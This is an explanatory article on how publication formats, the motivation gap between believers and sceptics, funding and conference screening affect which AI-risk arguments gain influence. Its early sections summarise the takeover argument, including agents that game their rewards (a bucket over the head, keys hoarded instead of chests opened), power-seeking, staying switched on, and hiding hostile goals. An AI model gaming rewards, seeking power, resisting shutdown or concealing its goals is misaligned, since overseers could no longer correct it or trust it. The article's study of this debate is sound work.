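# How publication format and incentives affect which AI risk arguments gain influence

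## AI risk arguments, their critics and the formats they are published in

An AI risk argument is an argument about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Both people who think it could and people who think it probably will not have published in books, journals, conference proceedings, internet forums, web essays, podcasts and videos. These channels differ in who checks a text, how long it takes to appear and who reads it, so an argument may gain or lose influence for reasons that have little to do with its quality.

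Much of the early case that AI is dangerous came from outside universities. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, traces the field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, to the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, began to speak publicly about the danger in 2013, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the case to a wide audience the following year. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

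### The basic case

No single version of the case is official. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives six premises, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates in order to criticise them. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, gets by with three steps in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). In plain words the case comes to this:

1. People will be able to build AI systems that make and carry out plans and outdo humans at most important tasks, and they will have strong incentives to build them.
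2. Giving such a system exactly the goals its makers intend is very hard, so some systems will end up with other goals.
3. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so some of these systems will seek power over people.
4. Systems far more capable than people could succeed, and people could not take control back.
5. The outcome would be extinction or something comparably bad and permanent.

Small-scale examples illustrate the second premise. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers rewarded for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. The third premise rests on what Bostrom called instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful, such as staying switched on.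 Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so a reader can assign a probability to each and multiply them.

A sceptic, meaning someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely or the arguments for it weak, can therefore block this version by rejecting one premise. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) separates this case from a second route to disaster, through accidents or deliberate misuse, such as a small group using AI to design a pathogen. The second route does not require an AI system to have goals of its own.

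### Where people disagree

Some critics doubt that AI systems will become as powerful as the first and fourth premises require. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, took this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, and reject the view of AI as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. Much of their argument is that new methods take a long time to become products and then to be widely used.

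Doubts about raw capability have since lost ground. The philosopher Dan Williams, who leans toward the sceptics, recalls in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that in 2022 a panel of forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams concludes that the best remaining reasons for doubt concern the speed and scale of change rather than its direction. These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's position less than that of critics who expected the technology to stall, because a proof is little evidence of how quickly hospitals or law firms will change.

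Thorstad, a philosopher, attacks the second and third premises. Thorstad argues that showing power would help an agent reach its goals does not show that the agent will pursue power, let alone pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad compares power to money, which is useful for nearly everything, though most people who could use more of it do not rob banks. Thorstad accepts that training can produce somewhat wrong goals but finds no existing example where the goals are nearly as wrong as the argument requires. Grace similarly argues that alignment need not be perfect and that nobody knows how close is close enough.

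Part of Thorstad's evidence is weak. Thorstad asked a language model whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up cancer research, and the model refused on moral grounds. The refusal is good evidence that the model can recognise a monstrous plan, but weaker evidence about what a much more capable system would do. Thorstad concedes elsewhere in the paper that a system with hostile goals would have reason to hide them.

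Other critics think the debate has the wrong priorities. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards talk of extinction as a diversion, spread by some of the same people who invest heavily in AI companies. These critics point to harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased outputs, misinformation and the loss of privacy. Someone could accept all five premises and still think that present harms deserve more of the attention. Swoboda and colleagues examined the factual part of the claim and found no evidence that talk of extinction had driven the boom in AI investment; the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, though readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

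Another group thinks trying to slow AI is the greater danger. In *AI doomers will doom us*, Haldar argues that a real moratorium would need a worldwide enforcement body able to monitor every data centre, and chips that report on their owners, which Haldar believes would amount to a police state. By contrast, David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian members of parliament that so few companies make advanced chips that governments could control the supply, and that doing so would be worth it.

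Krueger also holds the last of the main dissenting positions, that mainstream safety researchers are too optimistic. Krueger told the same parliamentarians that interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), testing and alignment are technically inadequate for superintelligent systems. On this view, tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

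The computer scientist Scott Aaronson praised the book but is much less confident of doom than its authors. In a review with the same title, he doubts whether an AI system's goals are independent of its abilities in the sense that will matter in practice.

Summaries by opponents need to be read with some care. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort sceptical views "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", so they judge the views as they classify them. On the other side, El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, says that Yudkowsky and Soares, as well as the widely read forecast "AI 2027", treat human destruction or obsolescence as nearly certain. But the psychologist Steven Pinker notes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) that Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of that forecast, has put the chance of extinction from AI between one in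 five and one in three.

### Two communities, and what counts as dissent

Two groups of researchers do much of the arguing about AI risk. The AI safety community works mainly on loss of control and other catastrophic risks. Many of its members live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area and discuss their work on the forum LessWrong. Much of its money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. Transformer, which describes these ties, is itself funded mainly by one of those donors. The AI ethics community studies the harms of existing systems, such as bias and surveillance. Krueger dates the rift between the two groups to about 2016, when a growing number of AI researchers came to see superintelligence as a distraction. Co-authorship records are one way to measure how divided the groups are now.

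In this debate, a dissenting view is one that differs from that of most contributors to a particular venue. People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe are dissenters on LessWrong, while in university machine learning departments the dissenters were those who worried about it. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe".

In *Diary of a doomer 12 years arguing about AI risk part 1*, Krueger recalls joining a deep learning laboratory in Montreal in 2013 and finding that colleagues had hardly thought about extinction. After *Superintelligence* appeared, an email thread on the subject ran to 66 replies, and virtually everyone Krueger spoke to was dismissive or mocking. By 2016, according to the second part, mockery had mostly given way to polite lack of interest. Then language models made alignment methods commercially useful,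 and from 2021 established professors approached Krueger with serious worries of their own.

This is the memory of one participant, who believes that events have proved the worriers right. But Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer of a similar attitude, likening it to the suspicion people feel toward someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Opinion has clearly moved since. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which over half of 1,580 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Any count of dissenters should therefore specify when they expressed their views as well as the venue.

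Opinions also differ within each community. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 safety experts, many of whom held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But the interviewers found more opposition to such standard views than they had expected.

### The formats compared

Most formats have screening, a check that a text must pass before publication. Peer review is the best-known kind. A preprint is a paper posted publicly before or without peer review. Citation indexes, such as Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar, are databases that record which works cite which. The delays below are typical, but individual cases vary a good deal.

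| Format | Who screens | Usual delay | Do citation indexes record it? | Main readers | How a reply gets attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Publisher's editors | One to two years | Partly | General public, reviewers, students | Book reviews; a rival book |
| Journal article | Editor and peer reviewers | Several months to over a year | Yes | Academics in the same field | A formal comment, or a later article that cites it |
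| Conference paper | Peer reviewers and programme chairs | Three months or more | Usually | Machine learning researchers | A later paper; public reviews at some conferences |
| Preprint | Server moderators, without full peer review | Days | Google Scholar does; coverage elsewhere is uneven | Researchers, journalists | Another preprint; social media |
| Forum post | Moderators, then readers' votes | Minutes to days | Rarely | Members of the forum | Comments directly below the post |
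| Web essay | The author alone, or a magazine's editor | Hours to weeks | Rarely | Subscribers, journalists, policy staff | Comments; an essay elsewhere that links back |
| Podcast or video | Host or channel owner | Days to weeks | Rarely | General public | Comments; another episode |

Publication delays matter because AI changes by the month. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Books take even longer, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who published their essay in April 2025, announced a book version for 2027 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025).

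Web essays allow a much quicker exchange. On 26 September 2026 the magazine *Quillette* published Pinker's *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, which called most doom scenarios preposterous. Alexander answered on a personal site ten days later, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, and Pinker replied at length on 23 November. Many journals take longer than that to complete a single round of review. But the pieces sit on different sites, so a reader who finds one may never see the answer. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a rebuttal of Narayanan and Kapoor, likewise appeared on the project's own blog.

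The two sides also seem to differ in where they publish. Swoboda and colleagues found critics of extinction risk mostly in opinion pieces, blogs and social media, with hardly any systematic scholarly work, while authors worried about the risk appeared in both academic and popular formats. This is their impression of the literature, not the result of a count. They name an exception, and Thorstad's paper is another. If they are right, anyone who measures the debate through citation indexes will miss more of the sceptics' case than of their opponents'.

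### Four senses of influence

Influence can mean that people see an argument, believe it, cite or teach it, or act on it. An argument often has some of these effects without the others. *Superintelligence* reached a huge audience, but by Krueger's account it annoyed virtually all AI researchers, who discussed it largely because they felt they had to defend themselves. Thorstad cites Carlsmith to disagree with him. A course at Aalborg University assigns the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor alongside an opposing text by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a student may finish the course believing neither.

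People can also do what an argument recommends without believing it. Krueger recounts in the third part of the diary that AI researchers took up alignment methods because these made language models more useful, and that most of the newcomers did not engage seriously with the fear of extinction. Attention from officials is distinct from both belief and action. The World Bank hosts Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, which is evidence that the argument reached a policy institution, but not that the institution changed a policy.

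Before an argument can have much influence in any of these senses, someone must have a reason to write it and a channel must accept it. It must then reach readers or listeners and persuade some of them. After that, other authors may cite it and teachers may assign it.

Small differences at each stage can compound. Suppose a sceptic's argument were 80% as likely as a comparable argument for danger to get through each of five stages: writing, screening, reach, citation and teaching. If both sides started with equal numbers of arguments, reading lists would include about 33 from sceptics for every 100 arguments for danger. These figures are invented, and any real bias could favour sceptics at some stages and their opponents at others.

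## Who has reason to write: motivation, selection and funding

Somebody has to write an argument before any journal or forum can favour it. People who think AI may kill everyone have a strong reason to write, while people who think it probably will not have a much weaker one, unless something else motivates them. If the difference is large, the published debate will lean toward alarm even when every editor, moderator and reader is fair.

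### The motivation gap

Some writers on effective altruism forums call this difference in effort a motivation gap, and they trace it to what each side believes. Someone who comes to think that AI has a one in five chance of ending humanity will see an emergency and want others to know about it, and so may write essays, found organisations, raise money for staff and prepare answers to common objections. None of this requires bad faith, since a decent person would do roughly the same on learning of a danger that size.

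Someone who reads the case for AI risk and puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten thousand sees no emergency. They may be annoyed that they think others are wrong, but climate change, poverty or an ordinary job will seem a better use of a free month, so most doubters read an article or two and move on. A careful rebuttal would require learning the field's vocabulary, reading years of forum discussion and following subjects from neuroscience to economics, and believers might politely upvote it and then forget it.

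Sceptics who use the idea often compare AI risk with religion. Some Christians go from door to door because they think souls depend on it, but hardly any atheists would do the same. A householder who compared the missionaries' well-prepared answers with the jeering on an atheist web forum might conclude that the believers had the better case, even though the contrast mostly reflected how much each side cared. The comparison works whether or not the religion is true. The scientists who correctly warned that chlorofluorocarbons were destroying the ozone layer also cared more than the people who dismissed the warning.

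### What moves the critics who do write

If disbelief alone gives little motive to write, sceptics who do write about AI risk usually need another motive, which tends to affect the text.

Anger is a common motive for criticism. Some critics think AI safety advocates draw attention away from people whom AI already harms. Others want AI to advance as fast as possible and think people will die if it is delayed. Both groups think the advocates do harm, so they write to defeat them rather than persuade them. Party politics has a similar effect. Climate change was not a partisan issue at first, but once Americans associated it with the left, the right had a reason to attack it and to leave out whatever helped the other side. Critics who dislike prominent people attack their character. Critics who write for amusement look for the silliest claim in a literature, even though a fair reader would want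 them to answer the strongest.

A paid critic can be calm and thorough but will seldom reach a conclusion that displeases the funder. Curiosity probably distorts criticism least, but it rarely lasts for the months that a serious rebuttal takes, because there are always other errors online to correct.

A critic may also have good practical reasons not to be rigorous. Someone who wants to stop a law that would slow AI needs voters and legislators to find the fear of AI ridiculous, and a good joke may do more to achieve that than a long, careful paper. The text's poor quality then reflects its intended audience, and is weak evidence about how strong a case could be made for the same view.

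Hostile criticism also attracts attention. In spring 2024 the philosopher Leif Wenar published a hostile magazine article about effective altruism, and members of the movement responded with long discussions and several follow-up posts. At about the same time, Thorstad was presenting a polite, peer-reviewed case against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself to superhuman levels, and received a modest number of upvotes and a few comments. This is only one pair of cases, and people tend to respond more to an attack on themselves than to a technical paper. Still, a sceptic who saw both responses could reasonably conclude that polite criticism gets less attention.

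Criticism from inside a community only partly makes up for a lack of criticism from outside. Insiders write in terms that other members understand, which is one reason members take them seriously. But people who reject the group's basic assumptions tend to leave or never join, so the critics who remain share most of those assumptions. Many also depend on the group for their salary and friends, which makes it harder for them to conclude that the whole project is a mistake.

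The motivation gap explains the shortage of careful sceptical writing, but not how believers formed their views or why effective altruists settled on AI rather than some other danger. It also does not explain very well why so many AI researchers give extinction a substantial probability, even though their careers depend on progress in AI.

### Selection among arguments

The gap affects which arguments exist as well as how many people make them. Selection among arguments is any process that makes the arguments in circulation unrepresentative of those people could make. Some forecasters who discussed AI risk described how this might happen. A neuroscientist who doubts that larger neural networks will reach human abilities looks at the case for danger, decides it is wrong and goes back to work. An engineer who finds AI progress slower than its reputation suggests does the same. If pressed, they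 would probably give sketchy reasons, and believers would have replies ready. Those reasons might be much harder to answer after several years of full-time development, but nobody will spend that time on them.

One of the forecasters compared this with Christian apologetics, the reasoned defence of the faith. The world has many more full-time apologists than full-time opponents of apologetics, so the arguments look one-sided even to a fair-minded person who reads everything. Similarly, committed libertarians and Marxists often have answers to objections, while their opponents have never heard those answers.

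*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes at length from an essay in which the economist Philip Trammell worked out a sharper version. Trammell imagines people who meet an unusual claim and hear a first round of arguments for it. How compelling each person finds the arguments depends on their true strength plus a random error, which is as likely to make them seem stronger as weaker. People who find the arguments weak leave. People who find them promising stay, state their remaining objections and hear a second round in reply, and so on. After a few rounds, most of those who know the deeper arguments believe the claim, because the people who found the earlier arguments weak have already left.

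An invented example shows how this combines with the motivation gap. Suppose 1,000 people begin reading a five-step argument, and 70% of those who reach each step accept it. The rest leave at that step and count as dissenters. Suppose also that 30% of the people who accept all five steps write one text each in favour, while 5% of the dissenters write one text each against. The text counts in the last column are averages, so they include fractions.

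| Stage | Readers who reach it | Readers who drop out | Texts written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 15.0 against |
| Step 2 | 700 | 210 | 10.5 against |
| Step 3 | 490 | 147 | 7.4 against |
| Step 4 | 343 | 103 | 5.1 against |
| Step 5 | 240 | 72 | 3.6 against |
| Persuaded of all five | 168 | – | 50.4 in favour |

About 832 of the 1,000 readers (83%) reject the argument, but they write only about 42 of the 92 texts (45%). Someone who judged opinion by counting texts would wrongly conclude that a small majority of readers accepted the argument.

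The position also looks stronger to believers than these totals suggest. Of the 240 people who hear the whole argument, 70% believe it. The dissenters disagree about where it fails, so in print believers outnumber even the largest group of dissenters, those who left at the first step, by more than three to one. Each objection is also unpopular, because 70% of the people who considered that step accepted it. Trammell observes that believers can then feel very secure, because they know that most people who studied the matter agree with them, and they can show that almost everyone who knows the reply to a given sceptic's objection finds the objection mistaken.

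The calculation gives the same 92 texts whether or not the argument is true. All five steps may be correct, in which case 832 people each made a mistake somewhere, or the third step may be false, in which case the 168 believers missed the error. A reader who knew the writing rates could recover the true division of opinion by dividing the 50.4 favourable texts by 0.30 and the 41.6 hostile ones by 0.05. The reader would then know how far to discount the balance of texts, but still wouldn't know which side is right.

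Nobody knows the real writing rates, and the result depends heavily on them. Dissenters would produce 71% of the texts if 15% of them wrote instead of 5%, but only a quarter if 2% did. The example also assumes that each decision is independent of the last, but a reader who is sympathetic at one step is probably sympathetic at the next. A commenter on the post suggested that people actually sample all the arguments to different degrees and eventually tire of the subject, but thought this would make little difference to the result.

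Noosphere89 also reproduces an exchange about how weak early steps in a belief system may protect the later ones from criticism, even if nobody plans it, by driving away the people most likely to find fault with them. One participant compared this to the advance-fee scam, in which an implausible first email screens out everyone too careful to fall for it. A leader who is rude to outsiders may benefit in the same way, since fewer critics will bother to read the work.

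### How much the selection matters

The commenter Raemon objected that the quality of the critics is itself evidence. Raemon had hesitated over AI risk for years, suspecting that clever people could make a false case sound convincing, and became more worried partly because the critics who replied did not seem to understand the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad replies are evidence, but thought they are only weak evidence when selection is strong. That seems right, because the motivation gap would lead to hasty replies whether or not the argument was sound. A failed rebuttal that a capable sceptic had spent two years on would be much stronger evidence. Raemon has since met critics who addressed most of the real points, and came away with some new ideas about what to do but still thinking AI extremely risky.

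Defenders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reply instead that people in the field have disagreed with each other from the start. The institute was founded to build advanced AI quickly. Yudkowsky turned against that aim after re-examining the assumption that such an AI would be benevolent, and by their account the institute lost an early donor as a result, Peter Thiel, who had liked its optimism. They argue that a group that reversed its own founding view does not much resemble a team of apologists. They add that both sides have been arguing for decades, so a reader concerned about selection has to search a little more but need not give up on judging the arguments. But Yudkowsky changed his mind in the institute's first few years, which is little evidence about who applied for jobs there afterwards, when its views were well known.

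The same defenders point out that machine learning researchers far outnumber AI safety researchers and have money and professional pride at stake in AI being harmless. Krueger's memories of mockery in the 2010s fit this. Selection almost certainly worked against alarm in university departments then, but it may have mainly kept worried academics quiet without producing much sceptical writing, because a researcher who thinks a fear absurd, and whose colleagues agree, has no reason to write forty pages against it.

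Correct theories, when they are new, also have a few enthusiasts with elaborate arguments and a majority that has not looked closely. Some mature, well-supported theories show a similar pattern. Defenders of evolution, for example, have built large collections of answers to creationists. Noosphere89 adds that in some fields a few people are far more able than everyone else, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a small group understands more than others or has been misled by a selection effect. All these replies limit how much anyone can infer from the basic correction, but they do not refute it.

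### Who pays for the case for danger

In early 2024, a sceptic could fairly say that doubt about AI catastrophe had almost no funding. AI safety had dozens of organisations and hundreds of paid staff, while at most a handful of people earned a living by arguing that the fear of extinction was mistaken. The motivation gap alone would produce this result, because fear of AI may lead people to donate to groups that warn about it, and people without that fear have little reason to fund groups that argue against it.

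The best-known funder on the safety side is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. In late 2025 Transformer reported that Coefficient Giving had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to non-profits, universities and individual researchers working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI". Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, though the article criticised the field.

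Transformer found that the same small circle of donors funds much of the training of new researchers, including the programmes MATS and ARENA. Federal agencies have shown limited interest in funding alignment research, so researchers have few other sources of money. Funders, grant recipients and company researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area are also often friends, housemates or partners. People in the field told the outlet that everyone generally handles these ties in good faith, but a young researcher might still hesitate to say publicly that this circle's central worry is mistaken.

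Most of the $205 million presumably pays for research and training rather than for essays about extinction. A researcher on such a grant could publish reassuring results, and some do find that a feared behaviour is rarer than expected. The money still skews the arguments that get written towards the danger, because it lets more people think and write about the danger for a living.

### Who pays for the other side

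Sceptics who wrote about the motivation gap in 2024 expected company money to enter the debate once regulation began to threaten profits, and in 2025 it did. That August, Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, along with the politicians who support them. The newsletter article *The Influence Machine* puts the network's later total at more than $140 million in contributions and commitments. The network's non-profit arm, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors and has said it holds $50 million in reserve, according to *The propaganda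 campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026).

Industry-wide totals can mislead because AI companies have funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation. The Campaign Legal Center, in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), counted over $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. That sum includes money from Anthropic, which favours more regulation than Leading the Future does. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that a rival network, Public First, supports tighter rules and received $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit associated with the network, on condition that the money not go to elections. The two networks together spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing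 one congressional candidate in New York, Alex Bores.

White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto and AI super PACs had spent a combined $250 million by the end of the campaign. Crypto accounted for $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI.

These sums are of the same order as Coefficient Giving's grants, so both sides now have money. But a super PAC spends it very differently, on advertisements for and against candidates, and a candidate can oppose AI regulation and win without any voter hearing an argument about extinction. Leading the Future's stated aims concern innovation and China, and someone can share or reject them regardless of how likely they think catastrophe is.

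Paid promotion on social media is more directly part of the debate. In May 2026 WIRED reported that Build American AI was behind a campaign that paid influencers to praise American AI. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the story, *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, the campaign also paid them to warn about Chinese AI. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, stresses in its press release *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) that the campaign sought out influencers with left-leaning audiences and did not disclose the payments.

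In November, a larger investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, identified over 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles about AI. The investigator, Philip Dowdell, found that their links passed through the same tracking address, which he connected to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers for clicks. At least two dozen campaigns concerned AI. The most common arguments were that Anthropic and OpenAI were too "woke" and that the United States should sell chips to China. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers". Only three were cautionary.

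The evidence for a common system of links is good, but the payments are mostly inferred, and Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies. Even if every inference is correct, the campaigns paid for many short endorsements of other people's articles and did little to supply the long, careful case against catastrophe that sceptics say is missing.

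University salaries probably support the sceptical case more than company money does. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay as academics at Princeton, and a tenured professor gets the same pay whether they defend or attack the fear of AI. But this support is limited, because each sceptic still has to find time to write, and salaries like these don't build organisations whose staff answer objections full-time.

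The spending also shows that commercial motives can be unreliable. With data centres unpopular in both parties, the AI super PACs retreated after the primaries, and Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Their largest bet of the general election lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). A month earlier, Brockman had told OpenAI staff that there were no plans for a second $25 million gift to Leading the Future and called the matter a distraction (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). People who believe that AI may kill everyone are less likely to lose interest after a bad election than a company embarrassed by a campaign it funded.

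The claim that sceptics have almost no funding therefore still seems true of paid, full-time work on the argument that catastrophe is unlikely, but it is plainly false of opposition to AI regulation. Anyone who measures the debate by counting forum posts or journal articles will find little trace of the industry's money, though people who scroll through X may see many posts it paid for without knowing.

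### The cost of criticising a funder

Funding might also discourage critics from writing. The best-documented dispute about this concerns *Democratising Risk*, a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. They criticised the dominant approach to studying existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, for lacking a rigorous method and for building one set of values into its analysis. This was their own field, and neither denied that such risks exist.

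Cremer's post *Democratising Risk* (2021) described writing the paper it accompanied as an ordeal. The paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of them chosen because the authors expected them to disagree. The authors lost friends, collaborators and mentors. Some reviewers tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending important funders, and senior scholars warned privately that criticising leading figures could make it impossible to get funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Other people thanked the authors for saying what they would not dare to say. Cremer said the authors did not know whether the fears about funding were justified.

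The funders replied in the same discussion. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, apologised for what the authors had gone through and offered to pay for more such criticism. Another grantmaker wrote that the paper would not count against the authors or their institutions. A commenter speaking for Open Philanthropy said that whoever had issued the warnings did not speak for the foundation, and the head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, also expressed interest in funding critiques. Such public promises are easy to make, but later critics can try to hold the funders to them.

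Other readers thought the paper deserved its rough reception. One said it covered too many subjects, often made claims without arguing for them, and left obvious objections unanswered. The same reader asked what "tried to prevent" publication meant and whether anyone had threatened to withdraw money. Another commenter, who was about to start work at Open Philanthropy, noted that one author's institute had received steady grants even though it employed dozens of researchers with varied opinions. The other author's centre seemed to have received no money from the foundation since 2015, so it had no funding from there to lose.

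Nobody in the discussion produced a case of a funder punishing a critic. The author agreed that the evidence did not justify the scholars' fears, and said that personal experience with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the opposite. The author attributed the problem to people lower down, who had influence over junior researchers' jobs and acted as though the funder would retaliate. The belief that a donor will retaliate can suppress papers just as effectively when it is false. This effect would leave few traces, because the suppressed papers are never written. Claims that it is widespread are therefore hard to disprove, which is a reason for caution about them.

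The commenters also disagreed about what a fair funder would do. One argued that research grants should never depend on agreement with the donor. Another replied that an animal rights charity can surely prefer applicants who care about animals, and others thought it proper to stop funding people who repeatedly argue badly. But the people who judge whether a criticism is bad usually hold the view it attacks. A grantmaker may reject a sceptic's proposal out of bias or because they honestly find it unconvincing, and the rejection looks the same either way.

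## What journals, preprint servers, forums and companies let through

Anyone can start a blog, so nobody can completely silence either side of the AI risk debate, but researchers pay more attention to conference papers, preprints and posts near the top of forums their colleagues read. Reviewers, volunteer moderators and forum members decide what appears in these places, and company employees also need their employer's permission to publish. The rules these people apply can favor one side, even though most of them are not thinking about the balance of the debate.

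### Conferences and journals

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences. Two of the largest are the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), held in July in 2026, and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), held in December. Authors submit a finished paper by a fixed date, several reviewers read it, and senior researchers decide whether to accept it. Hobbhahn's figure of three months is for the fastest conferences, and missing a deadline can add many more months. The deadline for position papers at ICML 2026 was 28 January, so a critic who wanted to answer an experiment published in February had to find another venue or wait a year.

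Reviewers for the main tracks of these conferences look for new results. A researcher who tests a language model for deception has a result to submit whether or not the model deceives its user. Someone who has spent a year working out why such tests prove little may have only an argument. In the 2000s and 2010s, this preference probably did the most harm to people who feared AI, because their case was largely philosophy about machines that nobody had built. Those people can now run experiments on real models, but a sceptic who thinks society will take decades to absorb AI cannot easily test that in a laboratory. Philosophy journals accept pure argument, but they are even slower, and few machine learning researchers read them.

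Many safety researchers outside universities do not submit to the conferences. In a 2023 LessWrong post quoted by Transformer, Krueger listed three reasons they tend to give: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to. None of these is a complaint about hostile reviewers, which suggests that much of the separation is voluntary. The answers are poor evidence that reviewing is fair, however, because people who never submit a paper will not find out whether reviewers are hostile.

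Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, gave Transformer another reason for not submitting to conferences. Researchers have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it meets, so formal acceptance does less for a reputation than it once did. But researchers who stay away miss criticism from people outside their circle. Some specialists in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods, which an ordinary reviewer might have pointed out. Those who do submit cannot count on careful criticism either. Reviewing is hard and unpaid, and enough overworked reviewers have handed the job to ChatGPT that ICML's organisers publicly condemned the practice.

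### Position papers

Both conferences now have a separate track for position papers, where people can submit an argument without a new result. In the 2026 call for papers, ICML's organisers told reviewers to judge mainly whether a position is compelling and deserves more exposure, even if they disagree with it. The organisers welcomed controversial topics and required every paper to include an "Alternative Views" section that describes and answers at least one credible opposing position.

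These rules are about as good as a dissenter could ask for. They still leave reviewers considerable discretion, because one criterion is whether a paper is likely to start a constructive and civil discussion, and a reviewer who finds a view offensive may sincerely think it won't. The author also chooses which opponent to answer, and may choose an easy one.

Conference position tracks can be hard to get into. NeurIPS opened one in 2025 and received nearly 700 papers. After withdrawals and a first check, the organisers considered 496 and accepted 40, or about 8% (NeurIPS, 2025). By comparison, ICML accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions to its main track in 2026, or 27%, according to its fact sheet (ICML, 2026).

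The NeurIPS organisers deliberately accepted few papers so that they could give each author more publicity and more help with presentation. They rejected some papers with high scores, including strong technical work that they thought too specialised for a broad discussion. In an update on the first round of screening, the organisers said they had prioritised papers with clear and easily accessible positions (NeurIPS, 2025). That makes sense for an event meant to start conversations, but it puts a subtle objection to a well-known argument at a disadvantage against a bold new claim. Some researchers complained that such a small selection would limit the range of viewpoints, and the organisers agreed that future tracks should aim to accept more papers.

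The reviewing also went badly. NeurIPS (2026) later disclosed that about 35% of reviewers did not respond. Decisions came so late that some authors missed other conferences' deadlines. For 2026 the organisers promised acceptance standards closer to those of the other tracks, a discussion period for authors and reviewers, and more weight on how well an author argues. They also asked authors to explain why their paper belonged in this track, and may reject papers that clearly belong in another. A critic who combines argument with a modest new analysis could have trouble in both this track and the main one, because the main track may expect more data and this one less.

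The NeurIPS organisers received 969 position papers for 2026, roughly 40% more than the year before. Their rules said that people must write the papers themselves and use AI only for light editing. They checked the submissions with Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote each passage of a text. Pangram flagged every passage in 28% of the position papers, compared with 2% of a sample of submissions to the conference's track for evaluations and datasets. After a finer-grained check, the organisers rejected 178 position papers outright and required proof that another 123 had followed the rules (NeurIPS, 2026). Together, these were almost a third of the position papers submitted.

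The detector can make mistakes, and the organisers used only ten text samples to test which kinds of editing it would flag. But it flagged none of the permitted kinds, and audits had put its false alarm rate below 0.1%. The gap between the two tracks is also unsurprising, because a language model can write a plausible opinion in minutes, while a new dataset takes more work. People who screen papers therefore have a new reason to distrust arguments presented without results, and that distrust will affect careful authors too.

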